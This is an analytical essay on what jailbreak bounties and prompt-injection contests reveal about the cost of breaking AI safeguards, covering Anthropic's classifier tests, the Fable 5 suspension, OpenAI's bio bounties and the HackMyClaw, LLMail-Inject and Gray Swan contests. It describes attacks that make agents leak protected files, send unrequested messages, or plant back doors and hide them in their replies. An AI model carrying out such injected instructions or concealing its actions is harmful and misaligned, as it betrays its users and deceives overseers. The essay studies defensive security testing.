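Anthropic gave two reasons why its demo was easier to beat than a deployed system would be. Entrants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them.

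The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question, though most people whose submissions it refused ran the grader again. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. These errors are too rare to explain five days without a pass.

In other ways the demo was harder than a real attack. Entrants had a week, while an attacker can work for as long as the product is on sale. Entrants also had to get answers to all the questions Anthropic had chosen, including the hardest. In the invited bounty, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. A real attacker who got stuck on one step could try another route, ask another company's model, or look in a textbook.

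The $20,000 prize also required a single method that worked on all the questions. Willison (2025), in his blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed by this requirement because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic's answer is that somebody who lacks the knowledge to check or complete the instructions is stuck if the model withholds even a few of the steps.

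Who is right depends on the attacker. The argument about steps is persuasive for a complete novice who has no other source. But a chemistry graduate who needs help with two steps out of ten would need only a partial jailbreak, and Anthropic's invited participants found many of those. The absence of a universal jailbreak therefore offers little reassurance about people who already know most of what they need.

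### The classifiers of 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, to test an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results of this line of testing for four successive designs.

The original design judged the user's message and the model's answer separately. The second design, the exchange classifier, judged the answer together with the conversation that produced it. This took 50% more compute, so the third design put a lighter classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity. It adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, by Anthropic's account, and the system refused 0.05% of real traffic in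 a month-long trial.

Participants got eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Hours reported by finders of universal jailbreaks |
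|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | |

The final design has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about one per 198,000 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 for the original. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Anthropic announced that no tester had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

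The counts are too small to give much confidence that the final design is stronger than the original. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability and a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The final design may well be stronger, since it pairs a probe with a classifier, and on a fixed set of recorded attacks that kind of pairing let fewer through than either part did alone. The T/3 bound gives an average of at least about 580 hours per universal jailbreak, less than the 1,000 hours that the invited bounty supported.

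The two-stage design gives another reason for caution. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it, almost three times as many as on the final design, and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty made the system look more secure than it was because the people best able to break it were not competing for the reward.

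The table also treats every successful attack as equally useful. Many jailbreaks make a model less capable, so the attacker gets less useful help. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the large difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces capability less.

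### The prize, the crowd's hours and the finder's hours

Three figures might be taken for the cost of a universal jailbreak. Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, used earlier, allows hours of work to be compared with prize money, though it dates from 1998 and is probably low for skilled people in 2025.

| | Public demo, February 2025 | Later test of the original design |
|---|---|---|
| Top prize | $20,000 | $25,000 |
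| Crowd effort per universal jailbreak | $462,500 | About $190,000 |
| Finder's own time | Not published | $3,375 on average |

The estimated cost of the crowd's time in the demo is about $460,000, based on 3,700 hours at $125 an hour. Counting all 13,960 visitors would raise it to at least $1.25 million. The estimate for the original design is rougher because Cunningham and colleagues reported attempts rather than hours. At the final test's rate of about 114 attempts an hour, the original design's 695,000 attempts would take about 6,100 hours, or 1,500 for each of the four universal jailbreaks. The people who found those jailbreaks reported an average of 27 hours.

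The cost to break a system is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could break it, and none of the three figures measures exactly that. Anthropic chose the size of the prize, which isn't a reliable upper bound because people were attacking the demo before there was any prize. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid comes to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, so most participants were working for interest, practice or reputation.

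The finder's own time is the closest measure of the cost to break a system, but it is too low because it leaves out equally skilled people who worked just as long and found nothing. If such people succeed one time in three, and each attempt takes 27 hours, a break takes an expected 81 hours, or about $10,000. A single team's hours could also be low by luck, which is one reason to prefer an average over several finders.

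Crowd effort, by contrast, overestimates the cost to break, because it adds the time everyone else spent failing to the best attacker's time. It would be accurate only if every entrant were equally likely to succeed in any given hour. It is still useful to a defender who worries about amateurs, since an attacker picked at random from the crowd would need something like the crowd's 1,500 hours. For the original design, the cost to break was probably between $3,375 and $190,000, and much closer to the lower figure.

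Some testers time one expert team, so they don't have to guess how many strangers tried to break a system. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that his team had needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later. He called this "a pretty rough metric". At $125 an hour, seven hours is $875. The result depends on how good the team is, but it can show that one model is about 40 times as hard to break as another.

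These figures are all costs of finding a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has found costs almost nothing until the company blocks it. Reusing the SHA-1 collision also cost almost nothing once its discoverers had published the files. Anthropic now runs a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers. One stated aim is to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks already in circulation.

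## Claude Fable 5 and the private bounties of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It argued that the model was safe to release partly because a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users because researchers at Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak that got past some of the safeguards, which the bounty result hadn't ruled out. OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since 2025, but it keeps the findings private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has won.

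### A thousand hours

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations, mostly ones that defend computer systems. It sold Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers that check requests. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

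In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on the cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Professional testing firms hadn't found one either. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

By the T/3 bound, 1,000 hours without a success imply with 95% confidence that a universal jailbreak takes at least about 330 hours on average, or about $42,000 at $125 an hour. Anthropic's first invited bounty, in 2024, supported a bound three times as high. If Fable 5's safeguards were as strong as those in the February 2025 demo, where one universal jailbreak took about 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be 76%. The bounty could therefore hardly have shown that the new safeguards were better.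 The comparison is rough because the demo's questions were about chemical weapons.

The institute's progress is better evidence of the cost to break, because that cost depends on the best-placed attacker. A skilled team that gets part of the way in a short time may need far fewer than 330 hours to finish, though it may also get stuck.

Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It wanted to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers first. To help with this, it began storing all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days.

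### The order of 12 June

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and got useful answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information anyone could find. It added that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't affect the classifiers, which are separate systems. This may all be true, but nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a jailbreak, and Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product. A contest with a published win condition avoids this kind of dispute.

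The other claim had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that their finding reached the Trump administration, partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. He added that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known case of the United States using export controls to restrict a particular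 frontier model on national security grounds.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said that the letter contained no details of the government's concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration's public reason was that hostile actors might get past the safeguards. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could do it, so could foreign adversaries. That inference is sound, but its importance depends on what the adversaries would gain.

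Anthropic answered that they would gain very little. It said the Amazon method had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had also acknowledged, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company still called the case borderline. It had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the method had got past them only within that margin, without reaching anything dangerous. Every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

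Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more ordinary coding work by mistake.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

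### What the critics had read

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour the report described was ordinary defensive work, and that no company could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Fable 5 was good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws, and that other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same.

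The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

The argument that the bypass unlocked nothing special also has a gap. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers had used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Weaker models could find those flaws too, so the report couldn't show whether the same method would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said the method hadn't exposed any such ability, but this covers only what the researchers got, and somebody else might have got more with more time.

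Other critics objected to how the government had decided. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An unnamed source told Axios that officials also disliked Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer because they considered her a "radical Democrat". The order may therefore be a poor guide to how serious the government's own experts thought the bypass was.

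### One bypass and all bypasses

"No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" and "a narrow bypass within three days" can both be true. Suppose safeguards must block 20 kinds of request, and any new trick has a 10% chance of working on each kind, independently. The chance that a trick works on at least one kind is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, while the chance that it works on all 20 is one in 10^20. So testers could find narrow bypasses every day for years and never find a universal one.

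A trick that works on one request often works on similar ones, so universal jailbreaks are much more common than the example implies. But the example is right that they are rarer than narrow ones, and Anthropic said as much on 12 June, when it wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. The absence of universal jailbreaks was never evidence that narrow ones were rare, just as the lack of a winner in Telegram's first contest was not evidence that its key exchange had no flaw.

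Whether universal jailbreaks were the right target for the bounty depends on the danger. Anthropic justified its focus on them by the risk of novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons. A skilled cyberattacker, however, may need only one unknown flaw in a widely used program and can do the rest herself, so a narrow bypass could be enough. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours therefore offers little reassurance about such an attacker, though she would still have to get the model to find a flaw that cheaper tools miss.

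### A scale for partial breaks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks by severity instead of only by whether they were universal. It worked on the draft with companies including Amazon and had published it by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. The scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

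A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools she already has?
- Breadth. On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- Discoverability. How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

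The first two questions measure what the attacker gets for her money. The last two correspond to Schechter's cost to break, which covers both finding a way to defeat a system and using it. A technique that needs months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public scores the maximum.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic says much weaker models did the same things as in the Amazon finding, so by its account the finding would probably score CJS-0. That result calls for some caution, because Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing its best product for more than two weeks over this finding. Amazon also took part in the drafting, which provides some check.

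The draft lets reviewers raise a score but never lower it. For example, they can raise it when a skilled attacker gets a single very damaging output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

A jailbreak's severity also changes as other tools improve, even if the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one model adds, but if several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreaks at zero.

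What counts as breaking a model's safeguards can also change when the company changes its rules, whereas the factors of RSA-1024 are fixed. In September, Anthropic said that the next version, Fable 5.1, could be used to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. This allowed much of what the Amazon researchers had used a bypass to get in June.

Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's standing bounty is for universal jailbreaks, so the programme gave people somewhere to send narrow ones. In its announcements, Anthropic promised to review submissions but didn't mention payment. The programme may be a first step towards paying for narrow jailbreaks.

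An unclaimed top prize would be more informative if companies paid for jailbreaks by severity level. Suppose a company paid $1,000 for a CJS-1 jailbreak and quadrupled the payment at each further level, up to $64,000 for CJS-4. If it paid dozens of people for the lower levels and nobody for the highest, outsiders could infer that serious breaks were harder to find than minor ones. This would be much closer to Schechter's procedure than a single prize for a universal jailbreak, provided the company published the number of payments at each level and entrants trusted its scoring.

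### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered to pay for universal jailbreaks in biology under a different arrangement. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

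OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms for 2026. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Standing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | 25 August 2025 | 23 April 2026 | Rolling, announced 9 July 2026 |
| Questions | Ten | Five | Not stated in the announcement |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July | $50,000 |
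| Reward for several prompts | $10,000 | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, in its desktop coding app | GPT-5.6 onwards |

Cutting the number of questions from ten to five may have made the prize much easier to win. If a prompt had a 60% chance of getting each answer, as in Anthropic's illustration, it would get all ten 0.6% of the time and all five 7.8% of the time. But OpenAI could have kept the hardest five, and GPT-5.5 may have had better safeguards than GPT-5.

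OpenAI vets the entrants in all these bounties. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they have legal cover but can't tell anyone what happened. In the first two rounds, the agreement explicitly covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A working universal jailbreak for biology could help somebody make a weapon, and publishing it would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The vetting also keeps out entrants who might use a successful jailbreak themselves. The reason for keeping the number of successes secret is much less clear, because Anthropic published that number for its 2024 bounty without revealing a working method.

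### Unclaimed or unreported

When OpenAI doubled the reward, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. Perhaps nobody had broken the safeguards, or somebody had and OpenAI paid her and fixed the problem, or OpenAI rejected a prompt that the entrant thought had won. An entrant whose prompt was rejected couldn't complain in public without breaking her agreement, so all three cases would look the same from outside.

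For example, suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong, and invited testers would win the prize on 60% of weak safeguards and no strong ones. Suppose also that the public hears nothing about the outcome.

| Chance that the company would announce a win | Chance that the safeguard is weak, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 0% | 50% |

If OpenAI would never announce a win, hearing nothing doesn't change the estimate, no matter how many experts took part or how large the prize was. A truthful statement that nobody had won would lower it to 29%. OpenAI can draw that conclusion from its own records, so the bounty may be very informative for the company and anyone it briefs privately.

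OpenAI's April terms promised $25,000 for the *first* universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. On 9 July, with 18 days of testing left, OpenAI raised the reward for both that model and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 prize was probably still unclaimed, since OpenAI would have had little reason to raise a prize somebody had already won. But the July announcement refers simply to "a universal jailbreak", so OpenAI may instead have decided to pay for more than one.

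The doubling is poor evidence that the system is hard to break. A company may raise its reward because nobody has claimed the lower one, as in Schechter's scheme. It might equally double the reward after paying a winner, because it wants the next flaw found sooner, or because a more capable model makes each jailbreak more dangerous. Without a record of claims, outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

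A larger reward changes who will try. A tester who would spend 100 hours on an attempt, worth $12,500 at Schneier's rate, needs at least an even chance of collecting a $25,000 prize, but one chance in four is enough at $50,000. She needs better odds if she values reputation, because the agreement stops her from publishing a success. Even so, the number of finds may not rise by much, as Google learned when it raised its own rewards.

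On 3 November 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported another increase, this one in OpenAI's general bug bounty, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Exceptional critical findings can now earn more than three times the $50,000 biology prize. Few people are equally good at both kinds of work, but for those who are, the alternative to the biology prize now pays more, which makes that prize a little more likely to go unclaimed.

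## Contests to trick AI agents through the text they read

Entrants in the jailbreak bounties attack a model as its users. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can send email or edit files. It has to read text written by strangers as well as text from its users. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. The attacker needs no account with the AI company and may never get a reply from the agent.

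From December 2024 to the end of 2025, contests run by Microsoft and the security company Gray Swan AI produced tens of thousands of successful prompt injections. In February 2026 a much smaller contest invited the public to attack a single assistant by email, and nobody succeeded.

### The email challenge of 2026

Fernando Irarrázaval built the smaller contest over a weekend. His AI assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Fiu read incoming email and could open a file of passwords. About fifteen lines of instructions told it never to reveal the file or run commands it received by email. Under the rules on the contest's website, HackMyClaw (2026), entrants could attack only by email, and the first to send Irarrázaval the contents of the file would win. He put up $100, and sponsors had raised the prize to $1,000 by 26 February.

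The contest reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so many capable people probably knew about it. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails by 20 February. Willison (2026) gives a later total of about 6,000 attempts by about 2,000 people, none successful.

The prize was small. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, $100 pays for 48 minutes of work and $1,000 pays for eight hours. About two thirds of the attempts came before the prize reached $1,000. Each person made three attempts on average.

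Entrants also learned almost nothing from a failure. Fiu had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval, and replies cost money, so a failed attack usually appeared only as a line in a public log. Irarrázaval thought an attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent twenty variations at once, but most of the attacks he saw were single attempts. He had published the assistant's configuration by 20 February, so an entrant could have built a copy and practised on it, though few people would have done that for $100.

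Fiu checked its mail every hour at first and later every three hours, so it read many attacks together. In the Hacker News discussion of *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), one participant predicted that the defender would win because clumsy attacks would make subtle ones in the same batch easier to spot. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise, but said using a fresh assistant for each email would have cost more. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume of mail suggested a coordinated security exercise.

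The agent also began skipping emails after a few hundred attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Google then suspended the agent's account because the volume of messages had triggered fraud detection, and took three days to restore it.

### A resistant model or a weak test

Willison thought the result fit other signs he had seen that AI companies were making prompt injection much harder by training their models against it. Irarrázaval similarly concluded that a capable model with fifteen lines of plain instructions had stopped every basic attack, though he wondered what sophisticated attackers with time and motivation could do. Willison still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a better attack would fail.

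If the attempts had been independent, the T/3 bound would imply, with 95% confidence, that a success takes at least 2,000 attempts on average. But the emails all went to the same wary assistant, which didn't read some of them properly. A real attacker would probably send one message among a user's ordinary mail, which the contest didn't test.

Irarrázaval's rules were realistic in one respect, because people who run such assistants often do tell them not to reply without permission. The test's main flaw was that it didn't include a weaker model for comparison. If a weaker model had received the same 6,000 emails and also kept the file secret, the test would have been too weak to show much about Opus 4.6, whereas a leak would have been evidence that Opus 4.6 itself made more of the difference. Irarrázaval wrote that he would include weaker models if he ran the contest again. One participant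 in hentrep's thread said that his own OpenClaw assistant, running on the model Kimi K2.5, gave away secrets to his friends without any attack. That suggests a weaker model might have leaked the file, but it is one anecdote about a different setup.

### Microsoft's forty levels

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which opened in December 2024, simulated an email assistant that could send messages. Entrants wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. In the hardest scenario, the message had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

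Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe five defences:

- Spotlighting marks text from outside and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.
- Prompt Shield is a classifier that flags suspicious text.
- An LLM judge is a second language model that looks for injections.
- TaskTracker checks the model's internal activity for signs that reading the email has changed its task.
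- The fifth defence combines all the others.

Microsoft tested each defence in four scenarios with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 40 levels. Entrants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see what the model wrote.

The first round of LLMail-Inject lasted eight weeks and drew 621 people and 370,724 attempts. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports that teams competed for $10,000, with extra points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others could. The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 of the 40 levels. Each defence guarded eight levels, so the winner must have beaten every defence, including the combined one, on at least four.

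Some defences were much better than others, however. The text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of attacks, while the LLM judge caught 99.4%, and beating it took five to six times as many attempts. If Microsoft had offered one prize for beating any defence, the contest would probably have ended with a win against the weakest one, and nobody would have learned how much better the judge was.

The winner told MSRC they would have liked to read the model's responses, because a real attacker would practise on their own account first. Persistent entrants got past the defences without seeing them. Fiu's attackers had even less feedback, but they also made far fewer attempts.

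Microsoft then strengthened the defences, blocked the first round's successful prompts and paraphrases of them, and ran a second round with $6,000 in prizes. This resembles Schechter's cycle of paying for flaws, repairing them and asking for more. The second round produced fewer successes, but it also had a quarter as many attempts, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the repairs worked.

Static tests can make a model look more secure than it is. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in older test sets succeed against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it on attacks from the challenge, and 32% succeeded. People who can keep adjusting an attack find weaknesses that a fixed list of a few hundred examples doesn't cover.

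### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan ran a larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in all 44 scenarios. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of breaks, speed and the first break of a model, so entrants had a reason to continue after somebody had won.

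The contest included instructions planted in outside material and direct attacks by the agent's own user, which are closer to jailbreaks. The planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and the direct attacks 5.7%. AI systems judged the entries first, and experts at the UK institute could review appeals. This reduced the risk that an entrant would lose money because a sponsor judged its own product too leniently.

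A second competition, which ran for three weeks in late 2025 and had a $40,000 prize pool, focused on planted instructions. Entrants had to make an agent take a harmful action, such as inserting a back door into a program, and in nearly all scenarios also had to keep its final reply from revealing what it had done (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

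| | Email challenge | LLMail-Inject, both rounds | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,000 | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 6,000 | 461,640 | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per person | 3 | 550 | About 900 | 585 |
| Successes | 0 | About 3,000 different prompts | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $1,000 | $16,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |

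The email challenge had more participants than Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, but they made only about one attempt for every 77 in LLMail-Inject. Its zero successes therefore come from many people who each made few attempts.

The late-2025 competition covered 13 models. The table lists the success rates for five of them and the average number of attempts per success, calculated from those rates.

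| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

Anthropic proposed this competition and advised on its design and on the paper, and its models were the most resistant. That deserves some suspicion, but Gray Swan hid the models' names and showed the models in a different order to each entrant. Claude models had also been the most resistant in the spring, when the field was larger.

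A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to these attacks. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a company trains its models matters more.

### Why many successes give a rate

A contest with a single prize ends at the first success, so it can show only whether anyone won. A contest that pays for many successes keeps running, so the organiser can divide successes by attempts to get a success rate. If the same people attack several models under the same rules, the organiser can also rank the models by that rate. A weak contest would make all the models look strong, but the 8.5% success rate against Gemini shows that attackers in this one could break at least one model.

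The results for Opus 4.5 show how misleading a single prize can be. Entrants succeeded against it about 60 times in 12,000 attempts, but in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If Gray Swan had picked one of the 37 at random and offered a single prize for beating Opus 4.5 in it, with the same number of attempts, there would have been a 65% chance (24 in 37) that nobody won. The chance is that high partly because each scenario drew only about 320 attempts on average, and more attempts would probably have succeeded in some of the other 24.

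At the 0.5% rate, the 6,000 attempts on Fiu should have produced about 30 successes. Opus 4.6 is a newer model and may be more resistant, but Gray Swan's attackers also had big advantages. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response. The actions were also related to what the agent was already doing, whereas Fiu's attackers wanted the one file it had been told to protect. Nobody has separated the effect of the newer model from that of the harder conditions.

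Repeating old attacks gives some evidence that newer models are harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% figure probably understates how easily a person could break it.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as the T/3 bound assumes, without the slowdown that Maillart and colleagues found in bug bounties. For a few models, the success rate jumped between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because entrants found an attack that worked and began reusing it.

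### What a success rate leaves out

The success rate depends on what the organiser counts as an attempt and as a success. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that entrants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the other conditions, chiefly hiding the attack, in only about half of those. Counting the action alone would almost double its success rate.

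Neither Gray Swan paper gives the hours entrants worked, so turning the success rates into a cost requires guessing the time per attempt. If each attempt takes three minutes and labour costs $125 an hour, an average success would cost $1,250 against Opus 4.5 and about $75 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Automation could make attempts much cheaper. Abdelnabi and colleagues generated 500 new prompts from patterns in the successful entries, with hardly any human labour per attempt, and ten of them (2%) worked on GPT-5.2.

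An average also hides differences in skill. If experts made 5% of the attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded one time in ten, while everyone else always failed, the overall rate would still be 0.5%. An expert would need only ten attempts on average to succeed, or about $63 of labour on the same assumptions, and by Schechter's definition the expert's cost is the one that counts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of the groups a single person had written every attack.

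The largest of those groups had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each one counts as a separate success, so a success rate combines the work of discovering an attack with the much smaller amount of work needed to reuse it.

Someone skilled enough to beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, can often beat the others too. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 in the rerun set worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. When a model enters can also distort its ranking. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring contest late, after entrants had practiced on other models for weeks, and Gray Swan warned that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

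Even a precise rate doesn't measure the risk to a real user. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, because real attackers rarely see as much of the conversation as the contestants did. They had also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. However, a real attacker can keep trying over several exchanges, which the contest didn't allow.

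According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. Repetition keeps the results current, but Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower attack success rate could mean either stronger models or harder tasks. The report also describes a new three-week public bounty with larger prizes, sponsored by several AI companies. It targets agents inside the software customers use, so entrants will have to get past more than the model itself.
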